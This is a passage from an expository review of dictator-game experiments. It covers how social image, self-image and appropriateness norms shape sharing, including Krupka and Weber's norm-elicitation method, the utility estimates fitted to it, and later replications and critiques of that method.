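To test the model, Andreoni and Bernheim gave dictators a way to hide their choices. Pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison divided $20, and at the end everyone in the room saw who had been paired with whom and what each had received. With a known probability, chance set the division instead of the dictator. In one version chance gave the recipient either nothing or all $20, with equal likelihood, and in the other it gave either $1 or $19. The audience could not tell whether chance or the dictator had decided. Each of the 59 dictators faced probabilities of zero, 25, 50 and 75 per cent that chance would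 decide. The experimenters asked for a decision only after telling the dictator that it would count.

When chance played no part, 57 per cent of dictators in the first version gave half and 30 per cent gave nothing. When there was a 50 per cent probability that chance would decide the split, 28 per cent gave half and 72 per cent gave nothing.

In the other version, where chance might give $1, the share of dictators who gave exactly $1 rose from 3 to 48 per cent as the probability rose from zero to 75 per cent, and the share who gave half fell from 69 to 34 per cent. In the version where chance might give nothing, no dictator gave $1 at any probability. Many dictators evidently chose whichever small amount others could attribute to chance, even when that meant giving $1 instead of nothing.

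A gift of $1 leaves the dictator with $19 however likely it was that chance would determine the gift, so a purely distributional preference cannot explain the change. Norm compliance could explain it only if people thought a gift of $1 was more appropriate because chance might have produced the same result, and it isn't obvious why they would.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that social image can affect sharing. It is weaker evidence about why people give in the standard dictator game, because Andreoni and Bernheim deliberately put their subjects in front of an audience that could identify them.

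Fehr and Charness make a similar distinction when they assess the wider evidence. They find that social image strongly affects behaviour when other people can see who did what. In a group experiment by Rege and Telle, for instance, people put 34 per cent of their money into a shared fund when their contributions stayed private, and 68 per cent when each person had to stand up, count out the contribution and write it on a blackboard. But Fehr and Charness doubt that social image explains much of the giving in anonymous experiments.

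### How much does self-image explain?

Self-image could still matter in an anonymous experiment, because dictators know what they have done. Grossman and van der Weele's model of wilful ignorance, which Fehr and Charness describe, treats a person as if they were two selves, one that acts and one that infers from the action how generous the person is. In the model, strongly generous people find out how their choice affects the other person and then act fairly, selfish people act selfishly whatever they know, and mildly generous people behave differently in the two versions of the experiment.

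Suppose the fair option costs someone $1, the good it does is worth 60 cents to them, and thinking of themselves as fair is worth another 60 cents. With full information they choose the fair option, because it is worth $1.20 to them. When the information is hidden, looking gives them an even chance of having to pay $1 for good they value at 60 cents, an average loss of 20 cents. They will stay ignorant if doing so harms their self-image by less than that. This explanation works only if not looking does little harm to people's self-image.

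Later experiments confirm that wilful ignorance exists but find a smaller effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 estimates from about 6,500 participants. About 40 per cent of people avoided the information. The share acting generously fell from 57 per cent with full information to 41 per cent without it, less than half the drop that Dana, Weber and Kuang found.

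The effect also depends on how the choice is presented. In an experiment by Grossman that Fehr and Charness discuss, about 45 per cent of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the truth. When they had to click one of two boxes, to learn it or not, 25 per cent chose not to. When they would see the information unless they clicked to refuse it, 3 per cent refused. Some of the ignorance in the first version may have been inertia, although people may also find it harder to excuse an active refusal.

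Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the self-image explanation more directly, with 6,421 subjects. They added a condition in which subjects divided money between two other people, with none of their own at stake. These subjects had no selfishness to hide, so if people avoid information only to hide their selfishness, nobody in this condition should avoid it. Fehr and Charness report that only 14 to 34 per cent of the avoidance disappeared, depending on the study. The rest came largely from other sources, such as a dislike of trading one person's payoff against another's, a wish to avoid bad news, inattention, confusion and laziness.

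This partly restores the case for distributional preferences. Someone who cares about the recipient but doesn't read the screen carefully will miss information they would have used. But someone who prefers not to face a trade-off cares about something besides the final payoffs.

Fehr and Charness conclude that self-image has a limited influence on sharing. They also cite a test by Carpenter and Robbett in which moral wiggle room did not significantly change estimates of distributional preferences. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, give self-image a larger role, drawing on a wider range of behaviour that includes excuses and self-serving memory. Fehr and Charness mention evidence of such memory from Carlson and colleagues, who found that some people, mainly those who had fallen short of their own standard of fairness, remembered being more generous than they were. People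 may well protect their self-image by misremembering what they gave, even if self-image has little effect on how much they give.

### Telling image from norms

Wanting to look good is hard to separate from following a norm, because a person can only look good by some standard. Fehr and Charness call social-image models essentially models of norm compliance. Andreoni and Bernheim assume that the fair split is an even one, but acknowledge that their theory does not explain why the standard seems to change when dictators have earned the money.

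When nobody is watching, a dictator who cares only about social image should keep everything, while one who has internalized a norm should still give. Experimenters can test this with a double-blind procedure, in which even they cannot link a decision to a person, but the results conflict. Andreoni and Bernheim cite experiments by Hoffman and colleagues in which dictators gave less under such a procedure and fewer of them split evenly. Fehr and Charness cite others in which hiding decisions from the experimenter made only a small and insignificant difference.

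Even in a double-blind game, the recipient is still an audience for the dictator's choice. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, compared a standard double-blind game with one that removed this audience by not telling recipients they were in an experiment. Andreoni and Bernheim cite this work as showing that what the recipient might infer has little effect on giving once the recipient is remote enough. The private game of Dana and colleagues offers weaker support for this, because the experimenters could still see who gave what. Its dictators gave $1.79 on average, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game run alongside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

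People who still give under full anonymity cannot be trying to impress others. They may be protecting their self-image, following a norm or acting out of concern for the recipient's payoff, and anonymity doesn't distinguish between these motives. Letting dictators leave the game or avoid learning how their choice affects the recipient doesn't separate image from norms either. A dictator who takes either option may be protecting an image, or may believe that the norm of sharing applies only to people who have been asked to share and know what their choice will do.

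A better test is whether people obey a rule in private when obeying leaves them worse off and helps nobody. Those who obey cannot be trying to look generous, although they may still want to think of themselves as people who follow rules.

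## Can ratings of appropriateness predict what people choose?

Norm compliance explains very little if the only evidence for a norm is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Whenever dictators give less in a new version of the game, an economist can suppose that the norm has changed. Testing the theory requires a measure of the norm that doesn't come from the dictators' choices. Krupka and Weber asked one group of people to rate how appropriate each action was, then checked whether the ratings predicted what a different group did with real money.

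### Paying people to agree

The raters were 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan who never played the dictator game. Each read about an anonymous "Individual A" in either the standard game or the bully game, then rated all eleven of A's possible actions on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". In the instructions, printed in a 2008 version of the study, Krupka and Weber defined appropriate behaviour as what most people agree is the correct or ethical thing to do, and added that someone might be angry with A for making an inappropriate choice.

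Raters received $7 for turning up. At the end of each session, the experimenter drew one situation and one action at random. Anyone whose score for that action matched the most common score in the room earned another $5 in Pittsburgh or $10 in Michigan.

This payment makes rating a coordination game, in which people gain by giving the same answer as others. The payments don't favour any particular answer, so everyone would collect the bonus even if they all called every action very appropriate. But raters can't confer, so each has to look for an answer that the others will also find obvious, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Krupka and Weber expect the shared judgement of an action to be that focal point. They left out a neutral score because its position in the middle might have made it a focal point too.

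A rater who sees nothing wrong with keeping all $10 but knows that most people disapprove will earn more by rating it inappropriate. The method therefore rewards people for reporting, rather than their own opinions, what they think the group believes, which is close to how Krupka and Weber define a norm.

Raters might instead coordinate on a guess about what most dictators do. Krupka and Weber think this is unlikely, because more than 80 per cent of raters called the even split very appropriate, and few could have believed that nearly all dictators choose it. They also cite their work with Rachel Croson on tipping and punctuality, in which foreign-born students in the United States gave different ratings depending on whether they had to match American students or people from their home country. These students were evidently reporting a particular group's standards, not just their own.

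### What the ratings predict

Krupka and Weber converted the four scores to −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averaged them across raters. Of the 199 raters, 107 judged the standard game and 92 the bully game.

| Final money: dictator, recipient | Action in the standard game | Rating | Action in the bully game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give nothing | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
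| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Leave the money alone | 0.93 |

In both games, raters judged the even split most appropriate and keeping everything least appropriate. The ratings differed mainly for the divisions in between, from $9 and $1 to $6 and $4, where raters judged taking significantly more harshly than giving. For example, they rated ending up with $6 as mildly appropriate when the dictator gave $4, but mildly inappropriate when the dictator took $1. When the dictator ended up with all $10, the difference was smaller and only marginally significant.

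Raters agreed less about dictators who give away more than half. In the standard game, 43 per cent called giving all $10 very appropriate and 26 per cent called it very inappropriate. On average, they rated every gift of more than half as less appropriate than an even split. A dictator with norm-dependent utility should therefore never give more than half, since doing so costs money and earns a lower rating.

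The ratings lead to two predictions about how behaviour in the bully game will differ from the standard game. The first is that more dictators will split the money evenly. A dictator who keeps $9 instead of splitting evenly gains $4 in either game, but loses 0.87 + 0.64 = 1.51 points of appropriateness in the standard game and 0.93 + 0.83 = 1.76 points in the bully game. The dictator will therefore prefer the even split if a point is worth more than $2.65 to them in the standard game, or more than $2.27 in the bully game. Dictators who value a point between those amounts will choose $9 over an even split in the standard game, where splitting evenly means giving money away, but will choose the even split in the bully game, where it means taking nothing. The same reasoning applies to every other division that favours the dictator, because each loses more appropriateness relative to the even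 split in the bully game.

The other prediction is that dictators who do not split evenly will be more likely to end up with all the money in the bully game than in the standard game. Ending up with $10 instead of $9 lowers the appropriateness rating by 0.16 points in the standard game but by only 0.07 in the bully game. In the bully game, people judge taking $5 from the recipient only slightly more harshly than taking $4.

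Together these predictions imply more choices at the even split and at the selfish extreme, and fewer in between. They leave open whether the average amount left to the recipient will rise or fall, because more even splits would raise it and more selfish choices would lower it.

### What other dictators did

To test the predictions, Krupka and Weber recruited 106 dictators and 106 recipients at the end of large science and mathematics lectures at Carnegie Mellon University. In the standard game, each dictator had an envelope containing ten $1 bills and received an empty one for the recipient. In the bully game, each envelope held five bills. Dictators went into the hallway one at a time, moved bills between the envelopes in private, dropped the recipient's envelope into a sealed box and left. Neither the experimenters nor the recipients could tell who had given what, so a wish to impress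 other people is unlikely to explain any difference between the games.

Dictators left recipients $2.46 on average in the standard game and $3.11 in the bully game. Nine dictators gave away more than half. Among the rest, 8 of 48 (17 per cent) split evenly in the standard game and 18 of 49 (37 per cent) in the bully game. The ratings predicted this increase, and a preference that depends only on final payoffs cannot explain it.

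The evidence for the other prediction is weaker. Among dictators who left the recipient less than $5, 16 of 40 (40 per cent) left nothing in the standard game and 16 of 31 (52 per cent) left nothing in the bully game. The percentage was higher in the bully game only because fewer dictators there left between $1 and $4. Krupka and Weber find the difference significant in a regression that adjusts for class size (p = 0.03), but a plain comparison of the two percentages is far from significant. In the 2008 version, which had 37 dictators in the standard game instead of 52, they reported a p-value of 0.10.

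Other experimenters have compared giving with taking while keeping the payoffs fixed. In *Applying Adam Smith's Theory of Moral Sentiments to elicited social norms*, Serdarevic and Tjøtta (2022) report that some of these studies find a difference in behaviour and others find none. Flage's synthesis, however, finds a difference on average.

### The price of appropriateness

Krupka and Weber next estimated how much dictators care about appropriateness compared with money. They assumed that each extra dollar is worth the same amount, so the utility of an action a becomes

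u(a) = β · π(a) + γ · N(a)

Here β is the weight on money and has nothing to do with the β in Fehr and Schmidt's model. As before, π(a) is the dictator's payoff and N(a) is the action's rating. They then used a conditional logit, a statistical model that turns utilities into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(u(a)) / Σ exp(u(b))

The sum runs over all eleven actions b. The action with the highest utility is the most likely choice, but dictators sometimes choose others, more often when the utilities are close. The estimates of β and γ are the values that make the observed choices most probable. The ratings come from people who never played, so dictators cannot have influenced the ratings to justify their own choices.

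The estimates were 0.656 for β and 1.858 for γ. With these weights, the two most prominent choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Utility in the standard game | Utility in the bully game |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or take all $10 | 6.56 − 1.49 = 5.07 | 6.56 − 1.67 = 4.89 |
| Split evenly | 3.28 + 1.62 = 4.90 | 3.28 + 1.73 = 5.01 |

Keeping everything is slightly better than splitting evenly in the standard game and slightly worse in the bully game, even though the money is worth the same in both. The differences are small, so the model predicts only a moderate shift in behaviour.

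To express γ in dollars, Krupka and Weber calculated what a dictator would pay to move from a very inappropriate action (−1) to a very appropriate one (1). This move is worth 2γ units of utility, and dividing by β, the utility of a dollar, gives 2γ/β = $5.66. They also tested whether dictators put more weight on appropriateness in the bully game and found no significant difference. In the model, therefore, behaviour changes because the ratings change, while the weight people give them stays the same.

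The published weights and ratings are enough to calculate the model's predicted frequency for each kind of choice. The table includes all 106 dictators, so its percentages for even splits are a little lower than those above.

| Amount left to the recipient | Standard game: actual | Standard game: model | Bully game: actual | Bully game: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
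| $1 to $4 | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| $5 | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| More than $5 | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The model correctly predicts that the share of even splits will rise, but by only about 7 percentage points, compared with 18 in the experiment. Each game had just over 50 dictators, so the difference could be due to chance.

Some of the $5.66 may be what people will pay for equality itself, not for complying with a norm. Within each game, the ratings rise as the division approaches equality, so an inequity-averse dictator would also appear to respond to them, and the estimate of γ draws on comparisons within each game as well as between the two. Krupka and Weber's strongest evidence for norms is therefore the difference in behaviour between the games. They deliberately did not test the two theories against each other.

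### Applying the ratings to earlier experiments

The same raters also judged the actions in several dictator games that other researchers had already run. Krupka and Weber could therefore fit their model to choices made by people who had no part in the ratings.

In an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, dictators could leave with $10 before the recipient heard of the game. Raters scored leaving at −0.07 on average, compared with −0.80 for keeping all $10 in the standard game. They scored staying and then keeping all $10 at −0.82. The payoffs are the same in all three cases, so raters objected mainly to keeping the money from someone who knew about it.

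With the weights that best fit this experiment, leaving has a utility of about 7.9, staying and keeping everything about 6.2, and splitting evenly about 6.1. This helps explain why most dictators left, including many who would have shared if they had been obliged to play. But raters disagreed about how appropriate leaving was, which the average rating doesn't show. The most common score was "somewhat inappropriate", but many raters chose each of the other scores.

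The ratings for List's experiment support his guess that the option to take makes giving nothing more acceptable. Raters scored giving nothing at −0.75 when dictators could only give and at −0.26 when dictators could also take a dollar. They also rated small gifts higher when taking was possible, but their ratings for gifts of $2.50 or more hardly changed.

In this experiment, one point of appropriateness was worth about $1.33 to a dictator, according to the estimated weights. The 0.49-point rise in the rating for giving nothing was therefore worth about 65 cents, which is substantial when there is only $5 to divide. The model correctly predicts that adding the option to take reduces even splits more than any other choice.

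| Source of the choices | Dictators | Weight on money, β | Weight on appropriateness, γ | Price of appropriateness, 2γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and bully games | 106 | 0.656 | 1.858 | $5.66 |
| Games with and without an exit | 183 | 0.811 | 2.304 | $5.68 |
| List's baseline and $1 version | 70 | 1.456 | 1.941 | $2.67 |
| All three together | 359 | 0.750 | 1.856 | $4.95 |

Norm-dependent utility can also explain why dictators avoid information. In the 2008 version, Krupka and Weber reported appropriateness ratings for the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which dictators could avoid learning how their choice affected the recipient. Taking $6 and knowingly leaving the recipient $1 was rated −0.66. Taking $6 without looking was rated 0.19, the same as taking $5 without looking, so a dictator who doesn't look gains nothing in appropriateness by giving up the extra dollar.

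These ratings imply that people who value a point of appropriateness at between about 62 cents and $1.30 will share when they know the consequences but take the money when they can avoid knowing. In the baseline, the fair choice costs $1 and is rated 1.62 points higher, so anyone who values a point at more than about 62 cents makes it. Taking $6 without looking pays $1 more than that fair choice and is rated only 0.77 points lower, so anyone who values a point at less than $1.30 prefers it.

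However, the $5.66 from the standard and bully games works out to $2.83 a point. At that rate, a dictator with average weights would still rather be fair than use the excuse, so under the model the avoidance must come from people who care less about norms or from the randomness in the logit.

### Do the same weights work in a new game?

Fitting separate weights to each experiment gives the model some freedom to match the data. A harder test is to use the weights from one experiment to predict behaviour in another, changing only the ratings. Krupka and Weber did this with the weights from their standard and bully games, and correctly predicted the main changes in behaviour when dictators could leave, when they could take a dollar and when they could avoid information.

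These successes are the best evidence that the ratings measure something that guides behaviour, because the researchers did not choose the ratings to fit the results.

The predictions were less accurate about how much people give. When Krupka and Weber applied weights from $10 games to List's $5 games, they predicted too much fairness. A dictator who keeps everything instead of splitting evenly gains $5 in a $10 game but only $2.50 in a $5 game, while the loss of appropriateness is about the same, so the formula predicts more sharing when less money is at stake. By the same reasoning, it predicts that dictators with $100 would almost never share, because the extra $50 would be worth about ten times the loss of appropriateness.

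The fitted prices suggest that people may instead weigh the norm against the share of the money at stake. The price was $5.66 when dictators had $10 to divide and $2.67 when they had $5, a little over half the money in each case. Krupka and Weber accept that much larger sums would probably require different weights. They found no significant differences in the weights across the three experiments, but with only 70 dictators in List's two versions, their tests could easily have missed a difference.

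### Changing who receives the money

Changing the recipient should also change how much people give if it changes what they consider appropriate. Eckel, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Using social norms to explain giving behavior*, tested this with 710 students at Rice University in Texas. Each student divided $20 three times: with an anonymous first-year student, with an anonymous student from their own entering class, and with the charity UNICEF USA, which was raising money for Covid relief in India. After each decision, students rated how appropriate each possible gift was in a matching game like Krupka and Weber's.

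| Recipient | Average gift | Gave nothing | Gave all $20 | Rating for giving nothing | Rating for giving half | Rating for giving all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | $6.54 | 29% | 6% | −0.48 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Student from own class | $6.44 | 27% | 2% | −0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Charity | $11.60 | 21% | 26% | −0.55 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

When the recipient was another student, an even split was rated the most appropriate gift and was also the most common one. Ratings of gifts to the charity rose steadily with the amount, up to giving everything, and almost half of the students gave it more than $10. Krupka and Weber's raters had agreed that an even split was most appropriate in every version of the game they judged, but Eckel and colleagues show that the most appropriate action can change with the recipient.

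When Eckel and colleagues fitted the same utility function, adding the appropriateness ratings improved the fit considerably. They estimated weights of 0.168 on each dollar and 2.130 on appropriateness. The calculation that gave $5.66 in Krupka and Weber's experiment gives about $25 with these weights, which is more than the students had to divide. Even allowing for the larger stakes, these students appear to have cared much more about appropriateness relative to money than Krupka and Weber's participants did, so a dollar value of appropriateness estimated in one group and setting does not carry over to another.

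Students also seemed to put about 50% more weight on appropriateness when the recipient was a charity than when it was another student. Eckel and colleagues propose that students were simply more certain of the norm for charities. A student who is unsure whether others approve of a large gift to a classmate has less reason to follow the average rating. When the researchers replaced the average rating with each student's own rating, the difference between charity and student recipients was no longer significant.

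This explanation fits only part of the data. Students agreed far more about how appropriate it was to give everything to the charity than to give everything to another student, but they agreed less about small gifts to the charity. Across all gifts, ratings for the charity varied slightly more. Students' own ratings also predicted their choices less well than the average ratings did, so noise in the individual ratings may partly explain why no difference appeared.

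A larger problem is that changing the recipient changes more than the norm. Someone who wants to relieve suffering has a reason to give more for oxygen and medical supplies than to a fellow student, whatever anyone else considers appropriate. Raters who recognise the same need will judge large gifts more favourably. Need could therefore raise both the gifts and the ratings, even if the ratings don't affect the gifts. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule this out. The charity's appeal was also longer and more urgent than the description of the student recipients, and always came last.

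The bully game avoids this weakness because the recipient is the same kind of person and can receive the same amounts in both versions. It is therefore better evidence that judgements of an action affect behaviour, although the experiment with charities shows that the ratings correspond to behaviour across a wider range of situations.

### When the ratings change and behaviour does not

Ratings of appropriateness can change without a matching change in what people choose. A University of Nottingham summary describes a dictator game by Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo in which some dictators learned how generous a peer had been. The peer's behaviour strongly affected how people rated generous and ungenerous gifts, but dictators with generous peers did not give more. If dictators gave appropriateness as much weight as Krupka and Weber estimated, such a strong change in the ratings should have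 had some effect on giving.

The ratings also predict choices less well in a game where people respond to one another. *Peer Effects in Pro-Social Behavior* (Gächter, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2012) studied groups of one employer and two employees. The employer set wages, and the first employee then chose how much costly effort to make on the employer's behalf. The second employee saw that choice before making their own. When both received high wages, the second employee's average effort rose from 1.42 to 2.07, on a scale from 1 to 4, as the first employee's effort rose from the lowest level to the highest.

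Both theories can explain why an employee's effort depends on a colleague's. An inequity-averse employee on a high wage may work to narrow the gap with the employer, but will not want to earn much less than a colleague who does nothing. Norm compliance could have the same effect, because separate raters judged the appropriate level of effort partly by what the colleague had done. But when Gächter and colleagues included money, inequality and the ratings in the same conditional logit, inequality had a significant effect on effort and the ratings did not.

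Gächter and colleagues then changed the rules so that only one employee, drawn at random, would affect the earnings. This removed the inequality between employees that had given the second a reason to match the first. As inequity aversion predicts, the first employee's effort no longer had a significant effect on the second's. But the proportion of employees willing to make any extra effort also varied between versions of the game, in ways the researchers found harder to reconcile with inequity aversion.

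## How far can the ratings of appropriateness be trusted?

The case for norm-dependent utility relies heavily on the ratings that Krupka and Weber collected. If those ratings measure something other than a norm, the fact that they predict choices is not evidence that people follow norms. For *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (2025), Huffman, Kohno and colleagues collected new ratings online in January 2024 from 751 Americans, a sample balanced by age, sex and political affiliation.

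Each person rated all eleven actions in either the standard game or the bully game, using one of five methods:

- Evaluators judged for themselves how socially appropriate each action was, and earned nothing extra for any particular answer.
- Guessers tried to name the evaluators' most common rating. One group could earn $2 for a correct guess and another could not.
- Matchers tried to give the most common rating among the people doing the same task, as in Krupka and Weber's method. Again, one group could earn $2 and another could not.

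The table averages the ratings of the five divisions that leave the dictator ahead.

| Group | Misunderstood the task at first | Giving $0 to $4 | Taking $1 to $5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 7% | −0.25 | −0.68 | 0.43 |
| Guessers, paid | 16% | −0.28 | −0.64 | 0.36 |
| Guessers, unpaid | 24% | −0.41 | −0.68 | 0.27 |
| Matchers, paid | 39% | −0.42 | −0.64 | 0.22 |
| Matchers, unpaid | 55% | −0.40 | −0.57 | 0.17 |

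Every group judged taking more harshly than giving. Only three of the paid matchers' 22 ratings differed significantly from those published in 2013. About one significant difference would be expected by chance in 22 tests.

Evaluators' ratings differed between the games about twice as much as paid matchers' ratings did, mainly because evaluators were more lenient about small gifts. Huffman and colleagues suggest that matchers are unsure what others will answer and fall back on the final payoffs, which everyone can see. Since the payoffs are the same in both games, this would make matchers' ratings of the two games more alike, and Krupka and Weber's method would understate the difference. But Huffman and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators may also have been giving their own opinions.

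Paying people made no significant difference to the ratings. For matchers, however, the instructions also differed. Paid matchers were asked what they believed, in the 2013 wording, while unpaid matchers were asked directly to guess the most common rating. The comparison between the two groups of guessers is a better test of the effect of payment.

### Fitting the new ratings to the old choices

Huffman and colleagues then fitted the norm-dependent utility function to the choices of Krupka and Weber's 106 dictators, using each set of ratings in turn. They compared the results with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), for which a lower score is better:

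AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of weights the model estimates and L is the probability it assigns to the choices people made. Every version estimates two weights, one on money and one on appropriateness, so any difference in their scores comes from L.

The evaluators' ratings scored 417.8, the paid matchers' 419.6 and the original 2013 ratings 420.9. The other three sets scored between 421.3 and 422.5. The gap of 1.9 between evaluators and paid matchers means that the full set of 106 choices is about 2.5 times as probable with the evaluators' ratings than with the paid matchers', an average improvement of less than 1 per cent per choice. A handful of dictators choosing differently could reverse the order.

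Such a small difference is a poor reason to prefer direct questions, especially since another comparison found the opposite. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure norms, describes experiments by Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough in which Krupka and Weber's method predicted behaviour better than two alternatives. Those experiments did not include the bully game.

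The scores support the conclusion that the choice of method hardly matters here. All six sets of ratings score within five points of each other, while a model that picked among the eleven actions at random would score about 508. Ratings from American adults in 2024 explain the choices of Carnegie Mellon students more than a decade earlier about as well as the original ratings do. But these results are only weak evidence for norms in particular, because any ratings that are low for keeping everything and high for an even split would capture much of the same pattern.

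### Has anyone repeated the choices?

Huffman and colleagues replicated the ratings but reused the original dictators' choices. No published experiment appears to have repeated the standard and bully games with new dictators. This matters because the main behavioural result, the rise in even splits, comes from small groups.

The closest evidence comes from Flage, whose synthesis mostly covers games in which the recipient starts with all the money. The average effect of taking instead of giving was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Of the studies he lists, 14 found that dictators were more generous when taking, 3 found the opposite and 16 found no significant difference. An experiment needs about 230 dictators in each game to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size, and Krupka and Weber had just over 50. The null results are therefore compatible with a real effect,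 though probably a smaller one than Krupka and Weber found.

Some related predictions can be checked against new choices, such as those in the experiment by Eckel and colleagues with students and a charity. *Dictator giving and taking* (Drouvelis, 2023) reports another example, a replication of List's games with 165 dictators in Botswana. When dictators could take one pula, the share who gave something fell from 92 to 64 per cent, and the share who gave exactly nothing rose by nearly 20 percentage points, from about 8 per cent. List's smaller groups had left this rise in doubt. It cannot be explained by dictators ranking final payoffs consistently, because a dictator with such a ranking who preferred giving something to giving nothing would not switch to giving nothing when taking became possible. Drouvelis did not collect ratings, so his experiment cannot show whether a change in the norm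 was responsible.

### Did the raters understand the task?

At first, 39 per cent of Huffman and colleagues' paid matchers and 55 per cent of their unpaid matchers failed a question about how they should answer. The paid group read the original instructions, which are confusing because they call for raters' own opinions but offer payment for matching other people's. This conflict cannot be the whole explanation, because the unpaid group did worse with instructions that called directly for the most common rating. Evaluators failed much less often, but the comparison is unfair because their only wrong option was obviously wrong. Everyone had to answer correctly before starting to rate.

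König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, tested whether the confusion affects the ratings. He had 1,228 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rate the standard dictator game under six sets of instructions. Some constantly reminded people of the payment, some resolved the conflict in the wording, and some offered no payment for matching. In his first experiment, only 52 per cent could recall whether they had been asked for their own view or most people's. In the second, he had people answer questions about the task before they began, and 69 per cent could. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two experiments, between the sets of instructions, or between people who understood the task and those who did not.

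König-Kersting suggests that confusion does little harm in this game because people's own views largely coincide with the common view, so someone who mistakenly gives their own view still gives roughly the right rating. A less reassuring possibility is that many participants answered carelessly, which would flatten the averages and make the versions look alike whatever the instructions. His average ratings ran only from −0.10 to 0.56, whereas other experiments typically report about −0.80 to 0.90. Huffman and colleagues provide better evidence that the method works despite confusion, because their paid matchers used the normal range of ratings and still came close to the 2013 results.

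### Could raters be agreeing on something other than a norm?

Raters are paid for matching each other's ratings, even if they agree for reasons other than appropriateness. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020) gave raters something else to agree on, and found that the ratings held up where people had a clear idea of what was appropriate but were more vulnerable where they did not. According to Charness and colleagues, the raters saw smiling or frowning faces attached to the possible ratings, and the distortion did not reappear in a second study.

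A larger experiment also found no distortion. Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, had 1,105 people in Britain rate a story about a doctor who ignores a beggar. The story mentioned an article describing the doctor's behaviour as "very socially appropriate", which gave raters an easy answer to agree on. People who could earn £1 for matching other raters were no more drawn to that answer than people who could not.

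Raters may also report what people usually do instead of what is appropriate. Charness and colleagues cite two studies in which raters could have based their answers on something other than the norm, such as a well-known law or information about other people's behaviour. Neither study found that this distorted the ratings. But in the experiment by Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo, the behaviour of a generous or selfish peer strongly affected the ratings. Those raters may have been reporting behaviour, or they may have believed that what is appropriate depends partly on what others do. The ratings alone don't show which, because injunctive and descriptive norms may influence each other.

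### Do people with a stake bend their answers?

Dictators who have just kept everything have a reason to rate doing so as acceptable. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) tested whether this affects ratings in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, with 114 students at Maastricht University. Thirty-eight rated the actions in a standard dictator game without playing it. The other 76 rated them after playing the game with €10, half as dictators and half as recipients. Each rater earned €10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched that of one other person in the same role.

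| Action | Did not play | Dictators | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all €10 | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| Keep €8 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Split evenly | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The groups' ratings did not differ significantly for any action. Dictators did not excuse keeping everything, and seeing what a dictator had just done did not change what recipients called appropriate. With 38 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest bias, but there is no sign of a large one.

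Erkut and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, in which people who had acted against their own stated idea of fairness later revised that idea to fit what they had done. The results may differ because of the question asked, since people can change their own opinion more easily than their estimate of everyone else's. The payment may also contribute to the difference.

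Fallucchi and colleagues tested the effect of paying raters for matching with 2,512 people who had completed a task and then rated a rule for paying them according to relative performance. The rule favoured some of them and penalised others, at random. Without payment for matching, those who stood to gain called the rule significantly more appropriate than those who stood to lose. With it, the gap disappeared. This qualifies Huffman and colleagues' finding that payment for matching makes no difference, because the raters in that study had nothing to gain from either answer. Unpaid ratings may be good enough when they come from bystanders, but not when the raters are affected by the rule.

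### What an average can hide

Raters can disagree even when nobody is biased. Among the 38 people in Maastricht who did not play, 55 per cent called giving away all €10 very appropriate and 32 per cent called it very inappropriate. The average rating was 0.21, which is closest to "somewhat appropriate", an answer only one of them chose. They agreed much more about the most common choices. Most called keeping everything very inappropriate (84 per cent) and an even split very appropriate (82 per cent).

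Some of the disagreement may reflect several norms existing side by side. Charness and colleagues describe work by Kimbrough and colleagues, who found that raters of the dictator game fall into groups with distinct patterns of ratings. Panizza and colleagues asked people to draw every set of views they thought others held, and the average person drew four or five for the dictator game. That number may be too high, because people asked to draw several norms may invent some.

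Averaging over groups with different norms can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose everyone rates an even split of $10 at 1, but half rate keeping everything at 0 and the other half at −1. Suppose also that every dictator values a point of appropriateness at $3.

- Dictators in the lenient half lose one point by keeping everything. That is worth $3, less than the $5 they gain, so they keep it.
- Dictators in the strict half lose two points, worth $6, so they split the money.
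- The average rating implies a loss of 1.5 points for everyone, worth $4.50, so a model that uses it predicts that nobody will split.

These dictators care equally about norms but disagree about what the norm is. An economist who fitted the average ratings to their choices would wrongly conclude that some care more about norms than others, or that they choose partly at random.

Schmidt, whose method Charness and colleagues also describe, let raters spread 100 tokens across the four possible ratings of an action, so that a person who was unsure could divide them. He found that people complied less with a norm when it was uncertain. People may therefore respond differently to two actions with the same average rating if the norm is less certain for one of them.

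The averages also depend on how researchers convert the raters' words into numbers. The usual scoring treats the step from "very" to "somewhat" inappropriate as equal to the step from "somewhat" inappropriate to "somewhat" appropriate. The raters' answers don't show that these steps are equal, and a different spacing would change the estimate of how much money people would give up to act more appropriately.

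### Society's view or one's own?

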